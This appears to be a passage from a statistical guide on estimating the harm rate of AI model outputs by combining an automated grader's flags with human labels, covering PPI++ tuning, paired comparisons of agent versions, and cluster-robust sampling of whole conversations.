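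estimated harm rate = harm rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the log − flag rate in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original estimator, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the grader. The auditor chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. In Li's simulated audits of 80 coding problems, the interval for the difference between two versions was 14.9 points wide with human-style reference labels alone, 19.8 with the original estimator and 14.2 with PPI++. Choosing λ from a small sample makes the intervals less reliable. The 95% intervals contained the true difference only 89.5% of the time with 20 problems, compared with 94.4% with 160.

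Using a grader saves little labelling when the aim is to compare two versions of an agent, partly because both versions mostly succeed and fail on the same problems. Li recommends labelling both versions' work on the same randomly chosen problems. Suppose the versions' success rates differ by 5 percentage points and their outcomes differ on a quarter of the problems. An 80% chance of detecting the difference within a fixed set of 300 problems requires about 217 labelled pairs without a grader and 202 with a fairly good one. If the result has to hold for future problems, the numbers are about 778 and 613.

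*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that one Rogan-Gladen calibration can be used for several models if the grader's errors are the same for all of them, whereas PPI++ needs human labels for each model. An auditor who can't run a full audit every month can still label 500 random unflagged responses to check whether the old miss rate looks plausible. If the miss rate among unflagged responses were still 0.82%, only about 1% of such samples would contain ten or more misses. In the second log, where the miss rate is 3.2%, about 96% would.

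### Sampling whole conversations

If reviewers have to read whole conversations anyway, the auditor can draw conversations at random instead of single turns. In its simplest form, the estimator becomes

estimated harm rate = flag rate in the log + Σ(hⱼ − zⱼ) / Σmⱼ

where sampled conversation j has mⱼ turns, of which people label hⱼ harmful and the grader flags zⱼ. For a large log, the standard error comes from the same calculation as for precision, with hⱼ − zⱼ − d × mⱼ as the residual, where d is the correction.

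*Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) develops a tuned version of this. It requires conversations to be independent of each other, but turns within a conversation may depend on each other in any way. Unlike the method of Hong and colleagues, it also allows a conversation's length to be related to its harm rate.

The guide glide's *Clustered data*, which documents a Python library, applies a version called Cluster PPI++ to simulated data on false statements by a chatbot. There are 8,000 turns in 800 conversations, and people read 40 of the conversations in full:

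| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 800 conversations | 3.9% | 3.2% to 4.5% |
| Human labels alone, 40 conversations | 8.3% | 4.2% to 12.3% |
| Cluster PPI++ | 8.4% | 4.8% to 12.1% |

The grader's own interval is narrow but misses the true rate of 10%. The guide also calls the Cluster PPI++ interval narrow, but that interval is only about a tenth narrower than the one from human labels alone. The guide's claim that 40 conversations are "all you need" is too optimistic on this evidence.

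Prediction-powered inference doesn't remove the risk of drawing too few clusters. If people read 20 of the second log's 200 templates in full, about 11% of such audits would include no fiction and estimate the harm rate at about 1.6% instead of 4.65%.
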